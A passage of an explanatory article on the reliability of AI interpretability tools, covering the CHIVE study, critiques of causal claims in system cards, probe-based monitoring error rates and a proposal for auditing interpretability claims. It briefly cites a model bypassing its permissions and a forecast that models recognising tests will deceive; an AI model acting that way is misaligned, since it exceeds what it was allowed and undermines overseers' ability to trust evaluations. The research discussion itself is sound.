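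CHIVE measures how useful the tools are, which is separate from how stable they are. An SAE could return the same features in every rerun and still add nothing beyond the transcript, while a noisy tool could provide a helpful clue. The experiment therefore does not show that the tools' readings are unstable or false.

Similar tools had helped agents in earlier tests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide a particular behaviour. Such training often leaves traces of concepts that are easy to notice because they appear nowhere in the prompt, but the cause of a natural behaviour is often already in the prompt. Success on fine-tuned models therefore does not show that the tools work on ordinary ones, and rerunning the earlier tests with new seeds would not reveal this limitation.

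In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's system cards, which often use these tools to describe what a model believed. One of their examples is the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is generally unclear how much the tool added.

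They also defend the tools, arguing that the behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in CHIVE and may have clearer internal representations. Most of the cards' examples also come with caveats about how far to trust the tools. Someone who repeated one of these examples without its caveat would be over-reading it.

### When a rough signal is enough

Demanding strong evidence at every stage would slow research, because weak results are often good guides to what to test next. In Smith and colleagues' one positive result with SAEs, the features quickly drew their attention to spurious correlations in their dataset. They could check these in the data and remove them, after which it no longer mattered whether another seed would have produced the same features. They add that simpler methods would plausibly have found the problem too, given more time.

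Karvonen and colleagues question how often interpretability tools produce ideas that researchers would otherwise miss. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and described each behaviour without its cause. For each behaviour, they asked each of two older Claude models ten times for five possible explanations. Both models included the cause that the tool had found in their first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts for every behaviour. The test was small, and the descriptions may have contained hints because people who knew the answers wrote them. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can still suggest hypotheses in other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts.

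Some safety uses need only a signal that is right often enough. Suppose a probe catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, the probe flags about 1,080 conversations, 80 of them harmful. Reviewers can find most of the harmful conversations by reading about 1% of the total. But only about 7% of the flags are correct, so a flag alone is poor evidence that a user had harmful intent.

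Stability across seeds matters less here, because the developer runs one fixed probe and can measure its error rates directly. The developer must measure them on the probe in use, with conversations like the ones it will monitor. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar approach to their research at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, judging progress by empirical feedback. Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

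This defence is convincing when a mistake would do little harm and someone will check the result, but it does not justify using the same result as evidence that a model is safe. In the example, the probe misses 20 harmful conversations, so some could have occurred even if it flagged nothing.

### Tracing what a claim depends on

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a system for catching such problems after publication. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network carries out the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Repeating each study with new seeds might only have made each team more confident in its own conclusion.

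Their proposal has three parts. A public platform would collect replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on random models or following a probe with a causal experiment. An auditing system would record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as dubious and alert the people following it.

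The forecast of deception from probe scores shows how this record could help. The forecast depends on at least three assumptions: that probe performance rises with model size, that the probe detects tests rather than their format, and that models which recognise tests will deceive. Manek's results challenge the first assumption and Devbunova's challenge the second, while neither power-law study tests the third. Even if each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%.

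Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic for such calculations, with humans checking the output. The main difficulty is choosing the probabilities. The 80% above is invented, and a number from an automated system could look much more reliable than the judgement behind it. Listing the assumptions without probabilities would avoid this problem and still show which ones nobody had tested.

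Lan and colleagues also answer two objections. Researchers who feel that a method needs no further checks if it works in practice would still have to define "works" and test the method in realistic conditions. Others may fear that standards will discourage new ideas, so Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that the community can revise or remove. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

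The platform would depend on volunteers, and checking other people's work currently brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues suggest public reviewer profiles and credit for partial contributions, but they have not yet tested whether these would attract enough people. Repeating an analysis with new seeds is not among the eight guidelines in the main text. If the record for each claim included the number of reruns and what changed between them, later authors could see how much support the original result had.
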